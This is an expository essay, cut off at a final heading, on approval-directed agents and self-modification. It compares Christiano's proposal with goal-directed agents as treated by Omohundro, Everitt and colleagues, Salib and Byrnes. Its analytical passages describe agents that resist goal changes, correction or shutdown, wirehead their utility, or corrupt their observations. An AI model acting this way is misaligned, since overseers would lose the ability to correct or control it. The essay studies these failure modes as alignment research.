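# Approval-directed agents and whether they approve of their own modification

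## What is an approval-directed agent and how does it choose?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects a particular person, its overseer, to rate most highly. The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcomes by some fixed measure. Much of the theoretical worry about advanced AI concerns goal-directed agents, because a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed approval direction in 2014. His essay survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a reference site that hosted a good deal of early writing on the subject.

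Part of the appeal of an approval-directed agent was that it could repair itself. Christiano thought it could change its reasoning, its way of deciding and even its overseer, and would look for flaws if people wanted it to. Whether he was right depends largely on what the agent maximises.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay has a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Writing R(a) for the rating Hugh would give to action a after long consideration, Arthur's choice is

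a* = argmax over a of E[R(a)],

where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would answer. In most cases Hugh never answers at all. R(a) is what he would say, and Arthur works from a prediction of it.

Christiano describes the goal-directed counterpart in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. U(w) is how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI performs the action a that maximises the expected value of U(w) given that it does a. Both rules maximise an expected value, so an approval-directed agent still optimises. The goal-directed rule scores worlds, so the agent must work out which action leads to which world, whereas Arthur's rule scores actions and leaves Hugh to work out where they lead.

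Consequences still affect the agent's choice through Hugh's ratings. Christiano says that Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to turn out better. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formalises this idea in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with a reward signal. The paper writes δ(s, a) for the human's approval of action a in state s, and requires only that δ(s, a₁) exceed δ(s, a₂) whenever the human prefers a₁ to a₂ in that state. An approval-optimal policy maximises expected δ in every state. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ. Because the human's approval already reflects long-run consequences, an approval-directed agent can set γ to zero and take the action with the highest expected approval now.

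Uesato and colleagues note that an approval-directed agent works as well as a goal-directed one only if the user knows the environment well enough that following approval step by step also gives the best total return. That may be true in a simple environment, but it usually isn't in chess against a strong program.

### The weaker party sets the limit

Suppose Arthur is playing chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins by force in twenty moves. A goal-directed program built to win would play it, but Arthur plays it only if Hugh, after thinking it over, would see that it wins. If Hugh would still call it a blunder after an afternoon at the board, the sacrifice gets a low expected rating and Arthur plays something else. A quiet pawn move can also get a low expected rating if Hugh might see its merit given enough time, but Arthur can't predict that he would.

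An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Christiano concludes that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. Given what Arthur can predict, no other procedure would earn higher expected ratings from Hugh, but the chess move with the highest expected rating isn't necessarily the best one.

Why would Hugh want such an agent, if it can't outdo him? Christiano's answer is that "Hugh's ability" here means something much more generous than what Hugh could manage on an ordinary working day:

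- Hugh only takes part in a hypothetical rating process, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and spend the time on a beach.
- The hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than would make sense if he had to take it himself.
- He can rate very small decisions. In chess he might rate the program's choices about which lines to explore, rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second and each gets careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.
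- He can have resources that the real Hugh lacks, such as powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight.
- His abilities can grow over time, since Arthur can advise him, or serve as overseer for a more capable successor (the seed of what later became iterated amplification).

The third point matters most and is the least secure. It assumes that good judgements about small steps add up to good overall play, which Christiano says holds if Hugh is coherent. He doesn't show how coherent a person has to be. At the end of the essay, he listed three big concerns, including whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and called himself cautiously optimistic.

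Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, returned to the problem in 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is the training scheme Christiano later built on the idea). Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring a phenomenon its supervisor has never heard of. A learned imitation of that supervisor would have no basis for rating the plan. Byrnes likes the intuition behind approval direction but rejects Christiano's way of implementing it, and he offers no solution to this difficulty.

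### Two boxes and a diamond

About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considered how much judgement the overseer needs, which matters if that judgement is the bottleneck. To score a whole future by how much he would like it upon reflection, he would have to evaluate billions of years of history, in worlds as strange to him as ours would be to the first farmers. That might take more knowledge than humanity has, and a radically wiser person than he is. But he argues that to score an action well enough to guide an AI, he needs to know "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more".

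His example is an AI that must pick one of two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think. Anybody could find out which box holds it with enough investigation, but the overseer doesn't have to.

The law of total expectation shows why this is enough. Suppose Arthur's evidence gives box A a 70% chance of holding the diamond. Hugh has all of that evidence and perhaps more, and he rates each box by his own probability that the diamond is in it. Hugh's extra evidence might raise his figure for A to 95% or lower it to 20%. But Arthur's expectation of that figure, averaged over everything the evidence might show, must be 70%, since otherwise Arthur's own estimate would have been wrong to begin with. Box A therefore has an expected rating of 0.7 and box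 B 0.3, so Arthur picks A, as it would if it cared only about the diamond.

The argument fails if Arthur knows something Hugh doesn't. Suppose Arthur watched somebody put the diamond in B, and Hugh would never learn of it, even after long thought. Hugh would still favour A, so Arthur would predict this and open the wrong box. The overseer therefore has to know "everything that AI system knows", which is difficult when the system is large and its knowledge is hard to read. Christiano hoped that AI assistants could bring the overseer's knowledge up to this level, but he called it a big open question whether they can.

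Still, there is a large practical difference between the two tasks. People can spend a week with some software deciding whether an action was good, and their verdicts can serve as training data, whereas nobody can carry out an idealised reflection on the entire future. In Christiano's view, this took the proposal from very speculative to something people could build with existing methods.

### Three ways of defining approval

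An approval-directed agent needs a definition of "the rating Hugh would give" that a computer can use. In the original essay on Arbital, Christiano sets aside how to build a clever machine and assumes a black box does the hard thinking. He then asks how to specify approval for three different boxes.

The easiest system to work with is one that can assign probabilities to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action a, the program asks it what number Hugh would give if he understood the current situation, were asked how good a is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. The program then takes the action with the highest expected answer. Upgrading the overseer only requires rewording the question. Hugh gets just a few hours because that will probably leave his values and beliefs much the same. If he thought for a thousand years, he might lose interest in the real world or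 become convinced that he lives in a simulation.

At the opposite extreme is a box that understands only perfectly precise statements, of the form "algorithm A returns output y on input x". Here the programmer needs a mathematical definition of what Hugh would approve of upon reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already tried something similar for goals, specifying a goal indirectly by describing a process for working out what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Christiano thought his specification was inadequate as a solution to AI control, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible if a machine pursued it without restriction. He was also hesitant about the corresponding definitions of approval, and was encouraged mainly that one could make any progress on such an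 extreme case.

The third box learns from labelled examples and has no other access to what "approval" means. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series, its observations and Hugh's approval. The cycle runs like this:

1. At time T, Arthur takes the action a with the highest predicted value of approval[T](a).
2. The clock advances and Arthur records a new observation.
3. Hugh may, if he likes, enter an approval value for any action at any time, including actions Arthur never took.
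4. Arthur updates its model and starts again.

A clever enough Arthur will realise that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh types in afterwards. The same realisation would be dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, because AIXI would then try to control what gets typed. Christiano claims Arthur wouldn't try to do this, because it compares actions by their predicted ratings and doesn't choose them for their effect on future entries. However, he adds that what Hugh says later depends partly on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's predictions about Hugh involve predictions about itself.

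If someone other than Hugh might one day enter ratings, Arthur can change its behaviour as soon as it expects those ratings, and in the worst case that change gives the intruder the opportunity to enter them. Christiano felt least comfortable with this version, though it was the closest to something people could build, and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. Yet in a later essay on Arbital, he names supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) as his preferred approach.

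### The bridge

Hugh also needs a policy for rating actions. The obvious one is to give the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. This would work if Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, and Arthur would in effect be following an instruction. If Arthur is at all uncertain, the policy can fail badly, as Christiano shows with an example about a bridge.

Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If the bridge is sound, driving is the best action and Hugh rates it 1. If the bridge will collapse, turning back is best and Hugh rates driving 0. The expected rating is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for turning back, so Arthur drives. The ratings don't reflect how bad a mistake is, so a fatal plunge and a needless detour both get 0.

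One of Christiano's two remedies is for Hugh to rate actions by what was best *ex ante*, given what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He doesn't know that, so crossing gets 0 even in the 99 cases out of 100 where the bridge would have held.

The other remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are, with a very low rating for a collapse and only a small penalty for excess caution. Say a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, and turning back gets 0.999 whether or not the bridge is sound. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but turning back now rates higher.

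| Hugh's rule | Drive | Turn back | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 | drives |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | turns back |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, 0.999 for turning back | 0.99 | 0.999 | turns back |

The 0.999 is only an illustration, but it matters that it is above 0.99. If Hugh docked more than 0.01 for turning back, Arthur would again choose to drive. On this scale, that would mean Hugh regards a collapse as less than a hundred times as bad as a delay, so he should want Arthur to drive.

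To give *ex ante* ratings, Hugh has to know what Arthur believed, which may be hard to discover. To rate by outcome, he needs a consistent sense of how much worse one result is than another, which people often lack. Christiano suggests doing both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. He also suggests that Hugh sometimes require Arthur to consult him directly in high-stakes cases, even when Arthur has correctly predicted the answer, so that Arthur will still consult him when the prediction is wrong.

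### What the design is supposed to buy

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Christiano's claim that approval-directed systems keep many of the benefits of goal-directed ones and avoid some of the worst pitfalls. The diamond example illustrates one such benefit, that approval of actions should be easier to specify than the value of futures.

The designers of an approval-directed agent also have to settle less in advance. A goal-directed agent may be permanently stuck with its builders' choice of decision theory, starting probabilities or way of handling infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent may also start with a bad decision theory, but if that theory recommends an action that people can recognise as repugnant, the overseer would rate the action badly and the agent wouldn't take it.

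Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail more mildly than goal-directed ones. A goal-directed agent with a badly specified goal would work hard at the wrong thing. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will be half-hearted, and Hugh will probably notice unless he approves of actions that conceal the problem.

This last claim has drawn the most direct objections. In the comments to a further essay on Arbital, Christiano reports one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a frequent critic of his. A machine that predicts humans might generalise that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and end up killing its users because doing so maximises the wrong quantity. Christiano thinks any human would find this a comically bad prediction of what people endorse, and that a decent predictor would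 notice the mistake or at least be unsure. Ryan Carey, another commenter, agreed for actions roughly like those humans take, but replied that an optimiser searches far beyond that range and may find extreme options that nobody foresaw.

Carey's objection seems the harder one to answer, because Arthur's rule contains a search for the maximum. If Arthur's estimates of Hugh's ratings contain errors, the action with the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be one that Arthur has overestimated. The search also favours actions that Hugh himself may rate too highly because he doesn't understand them. Christiano's reply in the original essay was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that no part of the system searches for mistakes to exploit. He thought the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent that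 way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

### Act-based agents, self-modification and stability

The Arbital essay that prompted these comments places approval direction in a wider family that Christiano calls act-based agents, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take. Narrow value learners take the action that best satisfies the user's short-term, practical preferences. All of them are guided by what the user wants done now rather than by a picture of the ideal future. A shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user.

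Christiano admits that the boundary of the approval-directed family is blurry. A person watching a chess program may prefer that it castle, that it keep its bishop, that it win, that people respect the research team, or that the person's own life go well. Each preference is broader than the last, and Christiano could not say where the important change occurs.

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own decision procedure, reasoning, goal or overseer, or replaces itself with a successor. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of the world it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code.

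A decision procedure is reflectively stable if it chooses to keep itself when it could rewrite itself. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *reflective stability* applies the term to one feature of an agent at a time. An agent is stable in some regard if it would only build successors that think as it does in that regard. For example, an agent that values only paperclips is stable in its goal, since it would only try to build other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer is not reflectively stable, because it accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might equally approve of building a maximiser, whose results would also be good enough.

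Arthur evaluates rewriting its own code like any other action a, by its expected rating E[R(a)]. Christiano therefore holds that an approval-directed agent inherits its stability or instability from its overseer.

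## Why do goal-directed agents usually protect their goals?

Unlike Arthur, a goal-directed agent usually has a reason to keep its goal whether or not anyone approves. The standard argument comes from Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he presented at an AI conference in March 2008. Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. One is a drive to protect their utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome.

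### Chess and checkers

An agent that pursues X rates every action, including changing its own goal, by how much X it expects to result. If it switches to pursuing Y, its future self will work for Y and produce X only by accident. The agent therefore expects less X if it switches, so it keeps its goal and resists anyone who tries to change it.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. If somebody tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because its future self is its main means of winning at chess, and a future self with other interests would play less chess and win fewer games. The robot would have this reason to resist even if it had no fondness for its goal.

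The agent makes this comparison before the change, using the goal it has at the time. The new robot might be delighted with checkers, but the old robot gives that no weight. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 presentation, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. By the original agent's standards, this is worse than having no goal, because its future self would work against its original goal.

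Omohundro expected agents to want improvements that leave their goals unchanged. A better search algorithm, for example, would help the chess robot for the rest of its existence. He also expected agents to study their own workings carefully before making such changes, in case an edit disturbed the goal. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking an agent out of its code or giving it an aversion to self-modification, since the agent could build another agent to do the work.

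Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. An agent whose utility depends on what its stored utility function looks like may want to rewrite that function, and one that is short of memory may delete parts it never expects to use. In a more realistic case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let its opponents see this to deter them. The 2013 essay adds examples of agents under pressure. A very poor agent might take money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather lose some of its goals than be destroyed. In each case the agent accepts the change because it expects to do better by its current goal.

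### Changing the policy or changing the goal

Omohundro assumes that the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when either assumption fails.

In their model, the agent takes an action at each step, receives an observation, and gets a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. The agent discounts later utilities by γ. To allow for self-modification, they give each action two parts, something the agent does in the world and something it does to itself:

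- In policy modification, the agent chooses the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is the whole rule that turns a history into an action.
- In utility modification, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its later self acts to maximise that.

By design, the agent in this model can make essentially any change to itself at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change. A program that improves at chess with practice still follows one rule for turning its experience into moves.

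What the agent does with this freedom depends on its value function, the formula by which it adds up the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three. Write u_now and π_now for the agent's present utility function and policy, and u_next and π_next for those it would have after the change. The value of an action is then:

- **hedonistic:** E[u_next + γV_next(π_now)]
- **ignorant:** E[u_now + γV_now(π_now)]
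- **realistic:** E[u_now + γV_now(π_next)]

V is the value of all later steps. Its subscript shows which utility function is used to score them, and the brackets contain the policy the agent expects to follow later. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that modifying itself will change its later behavior.

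### The same offer to three robots

Suppose Omohundro's robot has ten games left to play. It wins 60% of its chess games and would win 90% of its checkers games. It now gets a utility of 1 for each chess win and nothing for checkers. Somebody offers to change this so that it gets a utility of 1 for each checkers win and nothing for chess. There is no discounting, and answering the offer doesn't use up a game.

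If the robot refuses the modification, it can expect to win six games of chess. If it accepts, it will play checkers instead and win nine games. The hedonistic robot scores those nine wins with its new utility function, gets 9, and accepts. The realistic robot also foresees nine wins at checkers, but it scores them with its current utility function, gets 0, and refuses. The ignorant robot assumes it will keep playing chess whatever it chooses, so it expects a score of 6 either way.

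| Robot | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 9 | accepts |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | refuses |

Even the realistic robot would take some deals. If its owner were going to scrap it unless it agreed to alternate between chess and checkers, refusing would bring no chess wins. Accepting would bring five games of chess and an expected 5 × 0.6 = 3 wins, so the robot would accept, for the same reason as the defeated military system.

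Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, they showed that always choosing a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens is an optimal policy, because it gives the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. This is much more than the agent would get from checkers. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to 1 by typing a command. After doing so, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, its only goals are to survive and to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

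The ignorant agent provably gives exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no incentive either to damage its own circuits or to protect them, and it may damage them by accident.

The result for the realistic agent formalizes Omohundro's argument. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected total utility than the old one, and the agent never adopts it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its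 computations. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent. The newer theorem covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. An agent without this knowledge could still ruin its goal by mistake.

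A bigger problem is that the goal may be wrong. If the designers made an error in the utility function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. It may also stop itself from learning. Suppose the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent found out what people value. Those changes are losses by the agent's current function, so it has reason to modify itself to prevent them.

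### Scoring plans with the present goal

The observation-utility agent, which Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out as an alternative to reinforcement learning, scores the future in the way the realistic agent does. To a reinforcement learner, anything that pushes up the reward signal is as good as doing the task. An observation-utility agent instead predicts the history h of actions and observations that would follow from each action a, and applies its present utility function U_now to that history:

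a* = argmax over a of Σ P(h | a) U_now(h),

where the sum runs over all the histories that might follow.

Suppose the chess robot considers rewriting its utility function to return 1 forever and then sitting idle. It predicts the history that would follow and evaluates it with its current utility function, U_now, which returns 0 because the history contains no chess wins. The rewritten function would return 1, but the robot doesn't use it to choose its plan. Editing the function therefore doesn't increase U_now, and usually decreases it because the robot stops playing.

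Omohundro draws the same distinction in his talk. A chess robot will have a register in its memory that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess, but this would not help it if its goal is to win actual games.

An observation-utility agent can still cheat by corrupting its observations. If its utility function counts messages that report a win, a plan to hack the program that sends them gets a high score even from U_now. Everitt and colleagues add the same warning to their theorem, noting that a realistic agent won't tamper with its utility function but might tamper with the evidence the function takes in. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) applies a similar method to human evaluators, comparing later judgements with the values people held before the AI acted.

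### Would the agent improve itself at all?

Omohundro expected goal-directed agents to protect their goals and improve nearly everything else about themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) argues that an agent may have to give up those improvements to protect its goals. He points out that the usual reasons for people to fear a much more capable AI apply equally to an AI that is considering building one. If the successor has different goals, it could become a powerful rival to the AI that built it.

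An agent may fail to protect its goal even if it copies the goal into its successor. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might have an objective that gives it credit only for those it makes itself. A successor with a copy of this objective gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two AIs will compete for metal and the successor will probably win.

The first AI could avoid this by having both systems serve a single shared objective. But AI systems often learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the objective during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. The AI learned to value the keys themselves, and kept collecting them in a new environment with twice as many keys as chests. Similarly, the paperclip AI might have learned to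 value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective learned to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it would be wasting metal. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among its billions of parameters, which is one of the main difficulties people face in aligning AI.

The main objection is that an AI able to solve the alignment problem needn't fear its successor. Salib accepts this, and adds that such an AI might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. His conclusion therefore depends on the order in which AI systems become able to see the danger, improve themselves and align what they build. He expects the abilities to come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also thinks there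 are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned, so anyone looking for an aligned one will find many that are only capable along the way. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until somebody solves alignment, at least if the AIs get to decide.

However, an AI can start improving itself with just one upgrade that it can trust, even without a general solution to alignment. When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, commenters suggested faster processors, better models of the world, and temporary copies that the AI deletes once they finish a task. One argued that safe upgrades like these could make an AI clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe too. Another proposed changing in small steps and keeping backups.

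Salib replied that his argument concerns changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals, and that safer changes are less likely to transform its abilities. He also thought backups wouldn't help much, since an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. His point about backups is good and follows from Omohundro's argument, but his reply is weaker against the idea that many safe upgrades could add up. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, though they may not change in ways that people would like.

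Salib and his critics disagree about how risky an upgrade is, but they agree that the AI would decide by comparing how much of what it now values would come about if it changed and if it didn't. Omohundro's chess robot, the realistic agent and the observation-utility agent decide the same way. Christiano claims that act-based agents are an exception, and all of these arguments do assume that the agent scores outcomes.

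## Would an approval-directed agent choose to stay approval-directed?

In a 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano grants that rational goal-directed agents are reflectively stable. He says that whether approval-directed agents are too depends on the overseer. The overseer, Hugh, also rates actions that would change how the agent, Arthur, makes decisions, so Arthur will "want" to stay approval-directed only if Hugh prefers that.

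### Rewriting the rule by following it

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Rewriting its own decision procedure is something Arthur can do, so it belongs on the list of available actions along with moving a pawn or driving across a bridge.
2. Arthur estimates Hugh's rating of every action on the list and takes the one with the highest estimate. It has no separate rule for changes to itself.
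3. Arthur therefore rewrites itself if it expects Hugh to rate the rewrite above everything else it could do, and otherwise leaves itself alone.
4. So whether Arthur stays approval-directed depends on what Hugh thinks of the alternatives.

Let K be the set of available actions that leave the approval rule in place, and L the set of those that remove it. Arthur is still approval-directed after its next action if

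max over K of E[R(a)] > max over L of E[R(a)].

If the two sides are equal, it could go either way. Nothing in this condition favours approval direction as such.

Suppose Arthur orders stock for Hugh's bookshop and has four options. It can carry on as before, install a faster search routine that Hugh's technician has tested, replace its approval rule with the goal of maximising the shop's profit, or forbid all later changes to its own code. Hugh likes tested improvements. He distrusts the profit goal, which might lead Arthur to cheat the suppliers, and he dislikes the ban because he expects to find mistakes in Arthur and wants to be able to fix them. The first column of numbers below gives made-up ratings that match these opinions. The second gives his ratings after he has read a book by a successful retailer and now thinks the profit goal is an excellent idea, with his other opinions unchanged.

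| Action | Rating if Hugh distrusts the profit goal | Rating if Hugh favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Install the tested search routine | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replace the approval rule with a profit goal | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Forbid all later changes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Arthur's choice** | installs the routine | adopts the profit goal |

Before Hugh reads the book, Arthur installs the routine and remains approval-directed. After Hugh reads it, Arthur has the same code and the same options, but correctly applying the approval rule now leads it to give up approval direction.

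Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to adopt the ban on later changes, because the ban would protect all its future games. Arthur would have a reason only if Hugh approved. If Hugh gave the ban the highest rating, Arthur would adopt it and stay approval-directed permanently, even if Hugh later wanted it to change.

Hugh's opinions will also change as he learns. Christiano points out that a goal-directed agent wants to become wiser while its goal stays fixed, whereas an approval-directed agent also wants its overseer to become wiser. The overseer therefore isn't stable, but Christiano says the overseer's values are. For example, Hugh might rate orders from a certain wholesaler highly because he wants his customers to get their books on time. If Arthur shows him that the wholesaler is nearly bankrupt, he will start to rate those orders low, but he will still want the books to arrive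 on time. Christiano calls this a feature, and it does seem better than having an agent that is stuck with Hugh's old beliefs.

However, we are only assuming that Hugh's values persist. He may have learned from the retailer's book that a profit goal would serve what he always wanted, or the book may have changed what he wants. The new rating is 0.90 in both cases, and Arthur does the same thing.

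### The exception to goal preservation

Omohundro had written that systems would want to change their utility functions only in a few rare and artificial situations. Christiano replied in 2017 that act-based agents are generally an exception, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent protects its utility function. Omohundro had treated such preferences as somewhat pathological, but Christiano suspected they would be typical of powerful AI, as they are of humans. He saw no sign that they were unstable, and thought they were already very easy to implement.

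The argument for goal preservation relies on a comparison that Arthur doesn't make. The chess robot, like the paperclip-making machine in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, keeps its current goal because its future self is a means of achieving it. Arthur considers only the rating of the present action. If Hugh rates the profit goal 0.90, Arthur doesn't lower that rating to account for the approval its successor will fail to earn.

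Christiano explains shutdown in the same way. An act-based agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that it turn off. Its designers don't have to balance its incentives to make it indifferent to the button, and it doesn't have to learn anything new about what is good from the button press.

The exception would disappear if Arthur maximised its total rating over time. Suppose it expects to work for Hugh for another hundred days and to be rated 0.80 each day, but knows that Hugh will stop rating it once the profit goal is in place. It would then compare 100 × 0.80 = 80 for staying as it is with 0.90 for switching. It would refuse to switch even though Hugh rates switching above every other option, and it would have a reason to stop Hugh from making the change himself. Approval would then be Arthur's goal, and Arthur would protect it as the chess robot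 protects its goal of playing chess.

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, finds a similar exception in people. He accepts that a goal-directed agent's preferences about its own desires come from its goals, but thinks that ours mostly come from an "Approval Reward". He proposes that this brain mechanism makes it pleasant to think or act in ways that the people we admire would approve of, even when they aren't there. If those people would be impressed by someone whose desires change over time, we generally want our own desires to change too. He sees nothing in this mechanism that particularly pushes us to preserve our desires.

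Byrnes qualifies this in his footnotes. Approval also makes people want to meet and impress an actual person at some point in the future, an ordinary goal that they have reason to protect. What people admire also influences whom they admire, which can mildly lock in their desires. He doesn't think a goal-directed agent would become open to change just because its designers had often changed its reward function. At any given time, it would still have desires about the future, and so a reason to keep them.

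The human comparison is some evidence that a capable mind can lack a strong drive to preserve its desires. It is weaker evidence about Arthur, because the brain mechanism Byrnes describes is a hypothesis, and he expects AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to lack that mechanism unless programmers build it in.

### What follows from the rule

Three claims about approval-directed agents are easy to confuse: that they won't resist changes their overseer approves of, that they won't seek changes their overseer disapproves of, and that they will remain approval-directed.

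The claim about not resisting approved changes comes closest to following from the rule alone. To resist, Arthur would have to take some action, such as hiding its code from Hugh's technician. If Hugh wants the technician to edit the code, he will give hiding it a low rating, and Arthur won't hide it as long as it can predict that rating. But Arthur won't necessarily carry out every change Hugh likes, since a change rated 0.70 is still worse than the search routine at 0.80.

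Whether Arthur avoids changes that Hugh disapproves of depends much more on its predictions. If Arthur isn't sure whether Hugh has read the retailer's book and been won over, and gives this a probability of p, the expected rating of the profit goal is 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p). This is more than 0.80 once p is above about 0.88. So if Arthur is 95% sure that Hugh has been won over, but is wrong, it will replace its rule with a goal that Hugh actually rates at 0.05. Hugh can prevent this by rating the option of asking him first at 0.95. Arthur will then ask however sure it is, as long as it can predict that Hugh wants to be asked.

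Christiano thinks the most important predictions are easy. In his view, an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to know that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want to be lied to. Yudkowsky suggested that these predictions only look easy to a human. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan misleads somebody is objectively relatively easy compared with inventing the plan. That seems right for a plan to deceive Hugh, but a rewrite can be a mistake without deceiving anybody. Christiano also said that his argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, and few overseers will have rated many rewrites of an agent's decision procedure. The essay on Arbital acknowledges that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

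In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes adds a practical reason to worry about prediction. Even one person considers several plans a second in everyday life, so a useful population of AIs would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human could supply that many, so a learned substitute for the overseer would have to, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute and the real overseer disagree.

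Even if Arthur predicts ratings accurately, it might change itself without realising it. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, discusses this problem for a different design, an AI that scores each plan both by how many paperclips it leads to and by how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. A plan to remove the AI's own concern for human control, or to build a successor without it, would score very badly on the second test, so the AI wouldn't carry it out. But Byrnes grants that the AI might do these things accidentally or unthinkingly. Arthur might likewise install the search routine for its speed without realising that the routine also alters how it estimates ratings.

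Some operations inside Arthur aren't chosen for their ratings. Christiano notes that a program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. Checking first whether Hugh would approve would require moving more data, which would need its own check, and so on forever. He expects people to choose or learn such low-level routines because they lead to approved behaviour. But if one of these routines gradually changes Arthur's decision procedure, the four-step argument doesn't apply, because Arthur never compared that change with any alternative.

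For Arthur to remain approval-directed, Hugh must also prefer some action that keeps Arthur's rule to any that abandons it, whenever Arthur is able to abandon it. Better predictions don't help with this. If Hugh favours the profit goal, an Arthur that predicts him perfectly will certainly adopt that goal.

### Overseers who would end it

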